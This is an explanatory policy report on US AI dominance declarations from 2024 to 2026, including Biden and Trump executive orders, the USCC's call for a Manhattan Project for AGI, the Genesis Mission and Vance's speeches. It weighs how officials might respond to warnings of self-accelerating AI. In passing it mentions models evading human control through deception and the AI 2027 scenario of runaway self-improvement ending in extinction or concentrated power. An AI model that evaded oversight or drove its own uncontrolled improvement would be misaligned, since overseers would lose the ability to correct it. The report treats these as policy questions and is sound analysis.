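# United States Government Signals of AI Dominance, 2024–2026, and What They Predict About a Warning of Self-Accelerating AI

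## What counts as a signal, and US AI policy up to January 2025

The United States is home to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since late 2024 its officials have repeatedly declared that the country must lead the world in AI, or dominate it. A dominance posture is a government's declared aim of leading all rivals in AI, and the policies meant to serve that aim. The declarations had little effect on the pace of AI research until 2026, when AI companies warned that AI was speeding up its own development and asked for a slowdown. If US officials received such a warning and believed it, would they slow AI down or press on? Could anyone have predicted the answer from what they had said and done?

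One view is that the declarations should be taken at face value, and that a government that has made dominance its policy will treat a warning as a reason to hurry, since whoever gets self-improving AI first may keep the lead. The other view is that officials talk about dominance while doing so has no downside, and will change their position once a particular model frightens them. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a newsletter column from May 2026, gives some support to the second view. It describes officials who had scoffed at AI safety a year earlier and were now considering government review of new models before release.

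### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive tasks. Official usage is looser. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered a Pentagon committee to study technologies that could lead to AGI but didn't define the term. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the label passes to new models every few months.

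Self-accelerating AI is AI that does enough AI research to speed up its own further improvement. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Faster training code lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them build the next model, which may write even better code. People still set the goal and decide what counts as success.

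Recursive self-improvement is the full form, in which AI designs and trains its successors with little human involvement. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable. The difference between partial and full acceleration matters for policy because a company could truthfully warn of the partial kind without anyone knowing how far off the full kind was. A warning is any public or private claim, with evidence, that self-accelerating AI or another severe AI danger is near.

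A government that receives a warning can respond in four ways:

- Speed up. It puts more money, electricity or chips into AI, or removes rules, so as to reach the new capability before its rivals do.
- Carry on. It leaves the pace alone. Testing and voluntary promises belong here as long as they delay nobody.
- Restrict a particular model or company, while competitors stay free to continue.
- Slow development generally, through a limit or pause that covers all the leading developers.

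Governments can mix these. A president can clear the way for new data centers and take one company's model off the market on the same day. A general slowdown puts the US lead at risk, but restricting one model leaves the national pace roughly unchanged and may even help the company's American competitors. A government committed to dominance can therefore restrict one model without giving up any of its declared goals.

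### Who can act for the government, and with what force

Advisory commissions have the least force, because nobody has to follow their recommendations. A speech has no legal force either, but a president or vice president who gives one is in a position to act on it. A plan has more force because it assigns work to agencies, though they still need money and legal authority from elsewhere to do it.

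An executive order is a written directive from the president that can carry legal force. According to the Congressional Research Service's introduction, *Executive Orders*, an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. The Service's guide to presidential transitions adds that a valid order has the effect of law until a president, Congress or a court undoes it. Congress can pass a statute to override an order based on delegated power, but according to the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*, it cannot directly revoke one based on powers that belong to the president alone. Orders on AI policy have been at more immediate risk from the next president than from Congress.

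Executive orders also vary in how much they demand of anyone outside government. An order President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026 requires agencies to set up security reviews of frontier models, but companies may decline to take part. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, quotes a clause in the order that rules out any mandatory license or permit.

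An agency can use an existing law to give orders directly to a company. Ten days after that order, on June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless the department granted a license. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for something. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation requires (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

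No speech or plan could have done that, but even an act this forceful can be short-lived. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The restriction's legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules cover the "release" of technology, and the Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model's code or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

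An act of Congress ranks highest. It can bind companies, agencies and the president, and it stands until Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down or it expires. Rozenshtein thinks that if the government means to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to write the standards and the procedure. But an act's high rank doesn't mean it changes much. The Commerce letter, which ranks far lower, took two frontier models offline worldwide, while the legal duties in Section 1535 produce quarterly meetings and a report. That section required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, and requires the Pentagon to report to Congress by January 31, 2027. It lapses at the end of 2027.

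### Cheap talk and costly signals

An official act can be judged by what it costs the people who perform it, as well as by its legal force. Cheap talk costs nothing to say or reverse, so a government can say it just as easily without meaning it. A costly signal requires giving up money, power or freedom of action. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of cost, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, later applied to AI. A government can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can spend money at the start, for instance on test facilities, or take on costs that fall due over time, such as continuing verification of AI systems. It can also pay up front for something whose cost it can later offset, such as research into more interpretable models. In Quek's experiments, each kind could improve credibility when the cost was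 high, and the last kind could do so even when the cost was low.

By this reckoning, a declaration of AI dominance can be a credible signal. It ties a president's hands if voters, donors or party allies would punish a retreat, though it is hard to know in advance whether they would. Even signals that are clearly credible when sent can become unreliable later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes a "type shift" problem, in which officials leave or change their aims, and a "power shift" problem, in which the stakes grow until the original penalty for breaking a promise looks trivial. Both problems also apply to a domestic warning of self-accelerating AI. The officials who hear it may not be the ones who made the earlier declarations, and AI that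 improves itself would be a far bigger prize, and a bigger danger, than anything those declarations were about.

### Biden's policy, 2023 and 2024

American leadership in AI was federal policy well before Trump's second term. In *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023), President Joe Biden wrote that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment" and that leadership meant pioneering safeguards as well as technology.

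The enforceable part was a reporting duty. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. He directed the Commerce Department to make developers of "dual-use foundation models" report their training plans, the measures protecting their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. The term covered large general models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping novices make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

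This order's reporting section required companies to hand over plans and test results on an ongoing basis, but it did not require them to wait for approval. Platformer later described the order more broadly, as telling companies to test their models and share the results before release.

The Commerce Department also founded the US AI Safety Institute, inside its standards agency, to test models and write guidance. Biden set out the institute's role in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued on October 24, 2024. The 2023 order had called for this memorandum, which is nearly 40 pages long, according to the think tank CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

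Much of the memorandum reads like a plan to win a race. Its first objective is that the United States "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Biden told agencies to help bring foreign AI specialists into the country and to simplify permitting for computing facilities and their power supply. According to the White House's accompanying fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), intelligence on competitors' operations against the American AI sector became a top-tier priority.

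The memorandum also came close to addressing self-accelerating AI. Biden gave the institute 180 days to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The tests were to cover dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability to automate the development of other models with such capabilities. If the institute concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, it was to pass the finding and any recommendations to the developer, but the memorandum gave it no power to hold back a release. Of the four responses, this was carrying on, with better information. The 180 days ran until April 22, 2025, three months into the next president's term.

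### January 2025

Trump took office on January 20, 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order the same day. The revocation is weaker evidence about his AI policy than a separate repeal would have been, because it was part of a bulk repeal of Biden's orders and memoranda, the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Trump later put the total repealed at 78, in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The AI order is the 59th item on the list, between one on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on West Bank sanctions. The opening statement of purpose covers diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation, but not AI.

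The order's reporting duty ended, so the government lost a compulsory channel through which it might have learned that a developer was training something dangerous. The Defense Production Act stayed in force, so a later president could restore the duty by executive order. Trump left the October 2024 memorandum standing for the moment, but told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. The AI Safety Institute also survived, though the Commerce Department renamed it that June.

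Trump gave his reasons on January 23 in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump told his advisers to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that might conflict with that policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them.

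Both presidents wanted the United States to lead in AI, which limits what that goal can predict, since the government held it both when it demanded safety reports and when it stopped demanding them. Biden had measured success partly by safeguards and international norms. Trump dropped that condition, and his order mentions safety only in the title of the order he had revoked. It does not define "dominance", name a rival or set a budget. The declaration committed him to little, since another order could reverse it as quickly. The one likely obstacle to a reversal was political, because Trump had called existing AI policies barriers to innovation and would have to explain why he later wanted similar ones. The order contains no instructions for what to do if a company reports that its AI has begun to improve itself. Trump left the details of his policy to an action plan, which his advisers had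 180 days to write.

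## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-style AGI program

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, asked Congress to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). It came nine weeks before Trump made AI dominance official policy and was more specific than that policy. The Manhattan Project was the secret, Army-run American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

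Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects US national security. Party leaders in the House and Senate choose its 12 members, who hold hearings and publish a report each year. The commission is advisory and cannot set policy. It routinely calls for tough action, and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes its stance on China as generally hardline.

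All 12 members approved the 2024 report, but they voted on the whole document, which also covers online shopping, batteries and the Middle East. By MeriTalk's count, only six of the 32 recommendations focus on emerging technology. The vote therefore doesn't show that every member was keen on an AGI program, though they did agree to include it among the ten most important recommendations. The report is current as of October 11, 2024, so the commissioners did most of their work without knowing who the next president would be.

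### What the commission asked for

The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The two parts of this definition set different targets, so Congress could not have used it to tell when the program had succeeded. A system that matched an ordinary professional in every field would meet the first part but not the second, which is closer to what researchers usually call superintelligence.

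They then made two practical requests. One was for broad authority, with funding, for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, so a company that needs several years to build a data center and its power supply takes a large risk if its main customer could lose its budget the next year. A multiyear contract moves much of that risk to the government. Signing such contracts would have been a costly signal, because the government would have owed money for years and paid a penalty for backing out. But the commissioners named no sum, and Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters report, that they gave no specific investment strategies either.

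The Congressional Research Service estimated that the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of US economic output in its peak year. The same share of the 2024 economy would be a little under $120 billion. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by a member of the commission's staff, cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together invested at least $350 billion of capital in AI in 2025. A program on the Manhattan scale would have added about a third to what these four companies were already spending. Besides needing money, the companies were waiting for transformers, turbines and chips, and the commission's other request was about which buyers get served first.

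### How a DX rating works

The commissioners wanted Congress to direct the Secretary of Defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of Commerce Department rules. These rules fall under the Defense Production Act, which Biden also used to impose the reporting duty. The system's two ratings are DO, for ordinary military orders, and DX, for a few programs that the Pentagon's top two officials consider most urgent. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders.

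Suppose a company is building a data center for the AGI program and needs a large transformer, but the manufacturer has already promised its next two years of output to electric utilities. The company sends an order marked DX, with a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is for national defense. The manufacturer has ten working days to accept or reject it. It may not refuse because the utilities ordered first, or charge extra because the order is rated.

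The manufacturer then checks whether it can meet the delivery date without delaying other orders. If it can't, it moves the DX order ahead of the utilities' orders and any conflicting DO orders, however long those customers have waited. It also puts the DX rating on its own orders for steel and copper, so the priority passes down the supply chain. When two DX orders conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. The Defense Production Act shields the manufacturer from damage claims by customers whose orders it had to delay, and anyone who willfully breaks the rules risks a fine or up to a year in prison.

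The Pentagon gave this rating in 2007 to armored trucks built to survive roadside bombs in Iraq. Those trucks were a narrow category, but the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" could include chips, cooling equipment, generators and much else. DX orders have no priority over one another, so the rating helps less as the category widens. A rating also does not increase the supply of transformers, so the utilities' customers would wait longer. US priority rules do not bind the factories in Taiwan that make most of the leading AI chips.

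### Was China racing to AGI?

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but there was little published evidence for this.

The report's technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), opens by claiming that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favor. On AI, the USCC found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and models, while each country had some advantages in data. China was investing heavily and advancing fast, with "mixed success", and was developing AI for uncrewed military vehicles, military decision-making and "cognitive warfare". These efforts give an American government reason to worry about Chinese AI, but they don't amount to a crash program for AGI.

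Helberg had co-chaired a commission hearing on the subject on February 1, 2024. The agenda, in USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), includes a panel on China's "race" to transform its military with AI and quantum technology. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), a witness from the think tank CNAS cautioned that China's military uses of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy". Luong (2024), then at CSET, testified about investment, commercial development and China's AI rules.

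The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the 793-page report the day it came out and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He also found mistakes, such as several references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a description of OpenAI, a company, as a "closed model". China's best-known AI plan, from 2017, aims for world leadership by 2030, but Lovely pointed out that its target for the industry was about 1 trillion yuan, which suggests ordinary industrial growth. He compared the commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles, although it turned out to have four.

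The mistakes suggest that no AI specialist checked the draft, but they have no bearing on what China intended. The missing evidence is a more serious problem. The commission's members received classified briefings and can put findings in a classified annex, so they may have known more than they could print. A public plan from 2017 is also a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. But Helberg made his claim publicly, about a public report, and readers had no way to check it.

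Other analysts had taken the possibility seriously. In *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation and China's progress*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Hannas (2023) described Chinese progress toward general AI as a danger that had "terrified" him over the years. Part of the disagreement is about translation. English translators often render *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term in Chinese official documents, as "artificial general intelligence". According to Luong, who cites earlier research by Hannas and colleagues, the term means broadly capable AI and does not imply that it equals human intelligence. Chinese policy on "general AI" aims at things like higher factory output, so an American who reads the translation could easily mistake an industrial policy for a race to build superhuman AI.

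By March 2026, the commission's own staff were describing a Chinese strategy quite different from the one Helberg had described. Luong wrote that China hoped to lead by spreading cheap, openly released models through its economy, while American companies were betting on huge computing power. She noted that, among the largest known training runs of 2025, xAI's Grok 4 used about 33 times as much computation as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress".

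Luong left open whether China prefers this strategy or has adapted to a shortage of chips. The difference matters because a government that avoids the AGI race for lack of chips might join once it has them. Some Chinese companies also have bigger ambitions than their government's plans. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has said that AGI is its goal. The evidence in 2024 supported the claims that China wanted to lead in AI and that some Chinese companies wanted AGI, but not that the Chinese state was racing to build it.

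### The arguments over a national project

Helberg argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the global balance of power, so his case did not depend entirely on what China was doing. If AGI would bring a military advantage comparable to nuclear weapons, even a modest chance of China developing it first might justify a large effort. He also wanted faster permits for data centers, which would help American companies whether or not Congress created a program.

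Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case five months earlier in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the government to take charge of AGI development eventually, because he thought private companies could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies. He also argued that a comfortable lead is good for safety, because a country two years ahead can spend some months making a dangerous system safe, which a country two months ahead probably can't do.

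That is the best argument for a national project, but it works only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead for safety. The commissioners' recommendation includes no testing, no research into controlling AGI and no conditions under which the program should pause. Lovely objected that they wanted a race to superintelligence with no plan to control it. They could easily have added a safety clause, so its absence suggests that they were not thinking about the problem or did not consider it their responsibility.

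The omission would have mattered if a warning had come. By the program's own standards, a contractor that reported that its AI had begun to improve itself would have been reporting progress, so officials would have needed a reason from outside the program to treat the report as bad news. The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The United States began it largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere close, but the work continued, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left because of the finding.

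*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, made a different argument against the idea. None of the three was an obvious opponent of competing with China. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, but Schmidt is a former head of Google who had chaired a federal commission on AI and national security, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a military contractor. They argued that a Manhattan Project for AI assumes that rivals will let it succeed. If Chinese leaders believed that the project would let the United States dominate them, or that it might produce an AI nobody could control, they would have strong reasons to stop it before it finished. They would also have the means, since a computing site of that size is hard to hide from satellites and its staff would be a target for spies. China could start with espionage and covert sabotage of training runs,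 move on to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, bomb the data centers.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argued that any state making an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligent AI should expect rivals to sabotage it. It called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It urged Washington to prepare for the standoff, keep AI chips from terrorists and rogue states, and build more chips at home.

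Their argument relies on rivals noticing the danger in time, but software progress inside a company is much harder to see than a building. The argument also applies to private projects, since American companies' data centers are large and visible too, and China could fear what OpenAI or Google might build as much as what the Pentagon might. An official program would still make the threat easier to recognize, because the government would have announced a race to acquire AGI, whereas a company can plausibly claim to be selling office software.

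### What Congress and the commission did next

Congress neither created nor funded the program. The closest it came on AGI was the Pentagon study committee in Section 1535, which has no authority to build anything. Congress did fund some related work. Its tax and spending act of July 2025 gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare its scientific data for AI and to start work on "self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering". That is less than 0.05% of what the four big technology companies invested in AI that year. Judging by that wording, lawmakers regarded self-improvement as a selling point.

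Helberg became an under secretary of state in October 2025, but the commission moved on from his proposal to other priorities. According to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, the first priority in its 2025 report was a single federal agency for economic statecraft, which would absorb the offices that run export controls and sanctions. The commissioners still wrote about winning, and Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that they also called for a sweeping initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI. But they now gave quantum computing the emphasis they had given AGI a year earlier.

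USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to model weights. The commissioners found that China still lacked computing power. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) quotes their judgment that the gap was "substantial", largely because of US export controls.

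By then American AI companies had publicly asked for a slowdown, but the AI proposals that Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes are all about China. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that their sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needed. The commission had earlier asked for an AGI program with no safety conditions, but it now proposed licensing Chinese open-weight models. These models, whose weights anyone can download, would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit before Americans could use them in critical infrastructure, national security work or other sensitive areas.

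### The Genesis Mission

Officials continued to use the Manhattan Project comparison after the commission lost interest in it. By early 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling AI a second Manhattan Project. On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, that described a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The effort was to be led by the Energy Department, which descends from the wartime bomb program and runs the laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge.

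The Genesis Mission's aim is much narrower than AGI, which the order does not mention. Trump told the department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform, and to use it to train AI models for science and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. He wanted results in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors, and gave the department 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem. An AI system that could only speed up fusion research would count as a success for the mission, but would not meet the commission's goal of building AGI.

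The commissioners also wanted Congress to provide new funds and long contracts. Trump could not do that by executive order, and the Genesis Mission depends on whatever Congress appropriates. He also did not give AI suppliers a DX rating, so a data center for the mission gets no priority when ordering transformers.

Neither plan involved nationalizing the AI companies. The commission wanted to pay them to pursue AGI for the government, which would have become their customer for the most powerful systems and gained some say over how they were built. Under the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department controls its own platform and data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed on as partners, but they still develop their frontier models with their own money and on their own schedules. The mission puts the government firmly behind faster AI-driven science, but it gives officials no control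 over the work most likely to lead to self-accelerating AI. Nor does it give them a project of their own that they would have to halt if a company warned them about such AI.

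## Vice President Vance's Paris speech of February 2025

On February 11, 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, Vice President JD Vance explained the new AI policy to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-hosted the summit. The speech was Vance's first foreign address as vice president, according to the University of Arizona. Trump's January order had left "dominance" undefined, so the speech was the best early guide to what the administration meant by it. Vance also talked directly about AI safety, mostly with impatience, which may indicate how the administration would treat a warning.

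### The four points

Vance spoke for about 15 minutes. According to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he said near the start that his subject was "AI opportunity" rather than safety. He was drawing a contrast with Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, the first in the series. He said that such gatherings were often too risk averse, and that AI called for the opposite attitude.

The first of his four points was that American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide and that the United States would be the partner other countries chose when they adopted AI. This is a broader aim than having the best model, since it depends on foreign governments and businesses building on American products. Vance also promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with chips designed and manufactured there. This was still an ambition, since most of the leading chips came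 from Taiwan.

Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". He credited America's lead to its open regulatory environment and cited an estimate that over half of the roughly $700 billion to be spent on AI in 2028 would go to the United States. He said the action plan Trump had ordered would avoid "overly precautionary" rules.

Third, Vance said that American AI must be free of ideological bias and must not become a tool for censorship. He cited image generators that had portrayed George Washington as black.

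The fourth was that AI policy would favor workers. Vance expected AI to make them more productive and raise their wages, and he guaranteed them "a seat at the table" in major federal decisions. Sixteen months later, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his pro-worker views might become policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labor force.

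In a passage about electricity, Vance complained that friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. He then said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," but by building power plants and chip factories. He was contrasting talk with construction, and he did not claim that AI was safe. But he could have praised power plants without mentioning safety, and he did treat worrying about it as a losing approach.

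Vance also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He said the administration was troubled by reports that some were considering this, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He did not say how the United States would respond. His examples of onerous rules were the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law.

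### What Vance conceded about danger

Near the end, Vance said that none of this meant "that all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He didn't say which concerns remained or who would deal with them, so he committed the administration to very little. But the concession left officials free to test models for dangerous abilities later without contradicting him.

Vance did think that AI could be dangerous, at least when a hostile state had it. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, and to stop adversaries from gaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people".

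He closed with a story based on the same assumption. The day before, he had held a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He argued that if the West held back on AI because it might be considered dangerous, it would put at risk the project that Lafayette and the American founders began.

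If the danger depends on who holds the weapon, the safest policy is to make sure your own side has the best one, and slowing down makes matters worse. The weapon comparison doesn't fit an AI that its owner can't control, because such an AI would be dangerous no matter who owned it. Researchers who worry about recursive self-improvement worry mostly about this case, which Vance did not discuss.

Vance came closest to addressing recursive self-improvement when he talked about jobs. He said AI "is not going to replace human beings", and then that "It will never replace human beings." He was answering industry leaders who talked about replacing workers, and he added that almost all of the most immediate uses of AI supplemented people's work. But recursive self-improvement means AI replacing most of what AI researchers do, so Vance's claim, taken literally, rules it out. He probably wasn't thinking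 about AI research, though the automation of AI development had been discussed in Biden's memorandum less than four months earlier.

### The summit declarations in Paris and New Delhi

The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain also refused, while France, India, China, Canada and dozens of other countries signed. An anonymous White House official said it would be "inappropriate" to sign before Trump's action plan was ready, according to a report carried by KAWC (2025), an Arizona public radio station.

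That reason concerns timing, and it would have applied to almost any international text that week, including one the administration liked. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) interpreted the speech as putting innovation above international accords in general, and a government that wanted to keep its options open could have used the unfinished plan as a polite excuse. Either way, the refusal is poor evidence about safety, because the declaration was not mainly about dangerous AI and was not binding. Britain, which had started the safety summits, gave nearly the opposite reason for staying out. It said the text was too vague on global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security.

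The next summit met in New Delhi in February 2026, after Trump had issued his plan. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the delegates that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. He argued that AI could not deliver its benefits under bureaucracies and centralized control. Yet the United States joined China and Britain in endorsing the voluntary New Delhi declaration.

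The two summits suggest that the administration objected to outside authority over American AI more than to shared statements about it. The University of Arizona had already understood Vance's Paris speech this way. In it, he welcomed cooperation but opposed foreign rules for American companies. This objection doesn't rule out a slowdown that Washington imposes on its own companies, but it makes a coordinated slowdown harder, because other countries would want a way to check that the United States was complying, and the United States would want a way to check China.

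### Risk, Europe, or who should regulate?

Sympathetic commentators in the United States took the speech to be largely about Europe. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "full-throated rejection" of the European habit of regulating before harm occurs. The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative outlet, wrote that Vance was addressing the EU, the big technology companies and the Chinese Communist Party.

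Much in the transcript supports this, but Vance's complaints about Europe have little to do with dangerous AI. The two laws he named cover online content and personal data. He never mentioned the EU's 2024 AI Act, which contains its safety rules for the most powerful models. Someone could agree with everything he said about Europe and still want the US government to test whether a new model can help make a biological weapon.

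Vance argued that caution means losing growth and leadership, which is true and which most advocates of AI safety would accept. Whether caution is worth those losses depends on how likely and how severe the dangers are, and he said almost nothing about either. He gave no reason to think that the dangers discussed at the earlier summits were unlikely.

Vance said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. He argued that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, officials should consider whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent.

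This suspicion is reasonable. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a company of any size, so the burden is heavier for a small one. An AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford a large compliance department that its potential startup competitors cannot. Vance made the same point about the GDPR, which he said left smaller firms with endless legal bills and led some to block European users.

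If AI begins to speed up its own development, the first people to see it will be those running the most capable models inside the leading companies. These companies are the incumbents whose safety claims Vance viewed with suspicion, and a rule of discounting such claims would discount the earliest and best-informed evidence. Vance only told officials to ask who benefits, and an official could conclude that the public does. In practice, that requires someone in government who can check the company's evidence, and Vance did not mention the AI Safety Institute, which was the body best placed to do so.

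The speech is therefore better evidence of how Vance would treat someone who gives a warning than of how he would judge the danger itself, which he hardly discussed. His later statements may help check this.

### Vance on a pause, 2025

Vance repeated the Paris message on March 18, 2025, at a conference in Washington. Nextgov's *'We shouldn't be afraid of artificial intelligence,' Vance advises US workers* (2025) reports that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, hosted the conference and that Vance again played down the fear that AI would displace workers on a large scale. According to a transcript from The American Presidency Project, he recalled telling the Paris audience to embrace the future. He also said that Americans should not fear productive new technologies and that "we should seek to dominate them."

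Two months later, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance directly about a pause. They spoke in Rome after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV. Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) lists the effects of AI among the topics they discussed. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario published that spring by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, AI companies automate their own research and progress accelerates sharply, while fear of China discourages the US government from slowing down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarizes the scenario as ending in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

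Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then end up living under Chinese-controlled AI. He also said he looked to the Catholic Church more than to the American government for moral leadership on AI.

This is the most informative thing Vance has said on the subject, because Douthat's question was very close to the one a real warning would raise. Vance went straight to the race with China even when the premise was AI out of control, which supports taking the dominance posture at face value. But those who think the posture could change can point out that, three months after Paris, he had read a detailed account of self-accelerating AI and treated a pause as an open question.

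If Vance's worry about pausing is that China would carry on, a deal that reliably stopped both countries would remove it. Kokotajlo's team later proposed such a deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*, under which the United States and China would agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify each other's compliance. It would need only two governments, so it is not quite what Kratsios rejected in New Delhi. But Vance did not propose seeking one, and saying "I don't know" about a hypothetical emergency commits him to little.

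### Vance on danger and a slowdown, 2026

In Paris, Vance had presented safety mainly as a distraction. He sounded milder in 2026, when the administration was also taking up government tests of new models. After Pope Leo devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, to human dignity in the age of AI, Vance told NBC News that the part he had read "sounds very profound" (Scanlon, *Vance says Pope Leo's new encyclical 'sounds very profound'*). The Dialog, a Catholic newspaper, quoted him as saying that AI "does have some downsides" and that the administration was trying to balance safety against innovation. He announced no new policy, and thought the administration had the balance about right but would have to keep working on it as the technology changed.

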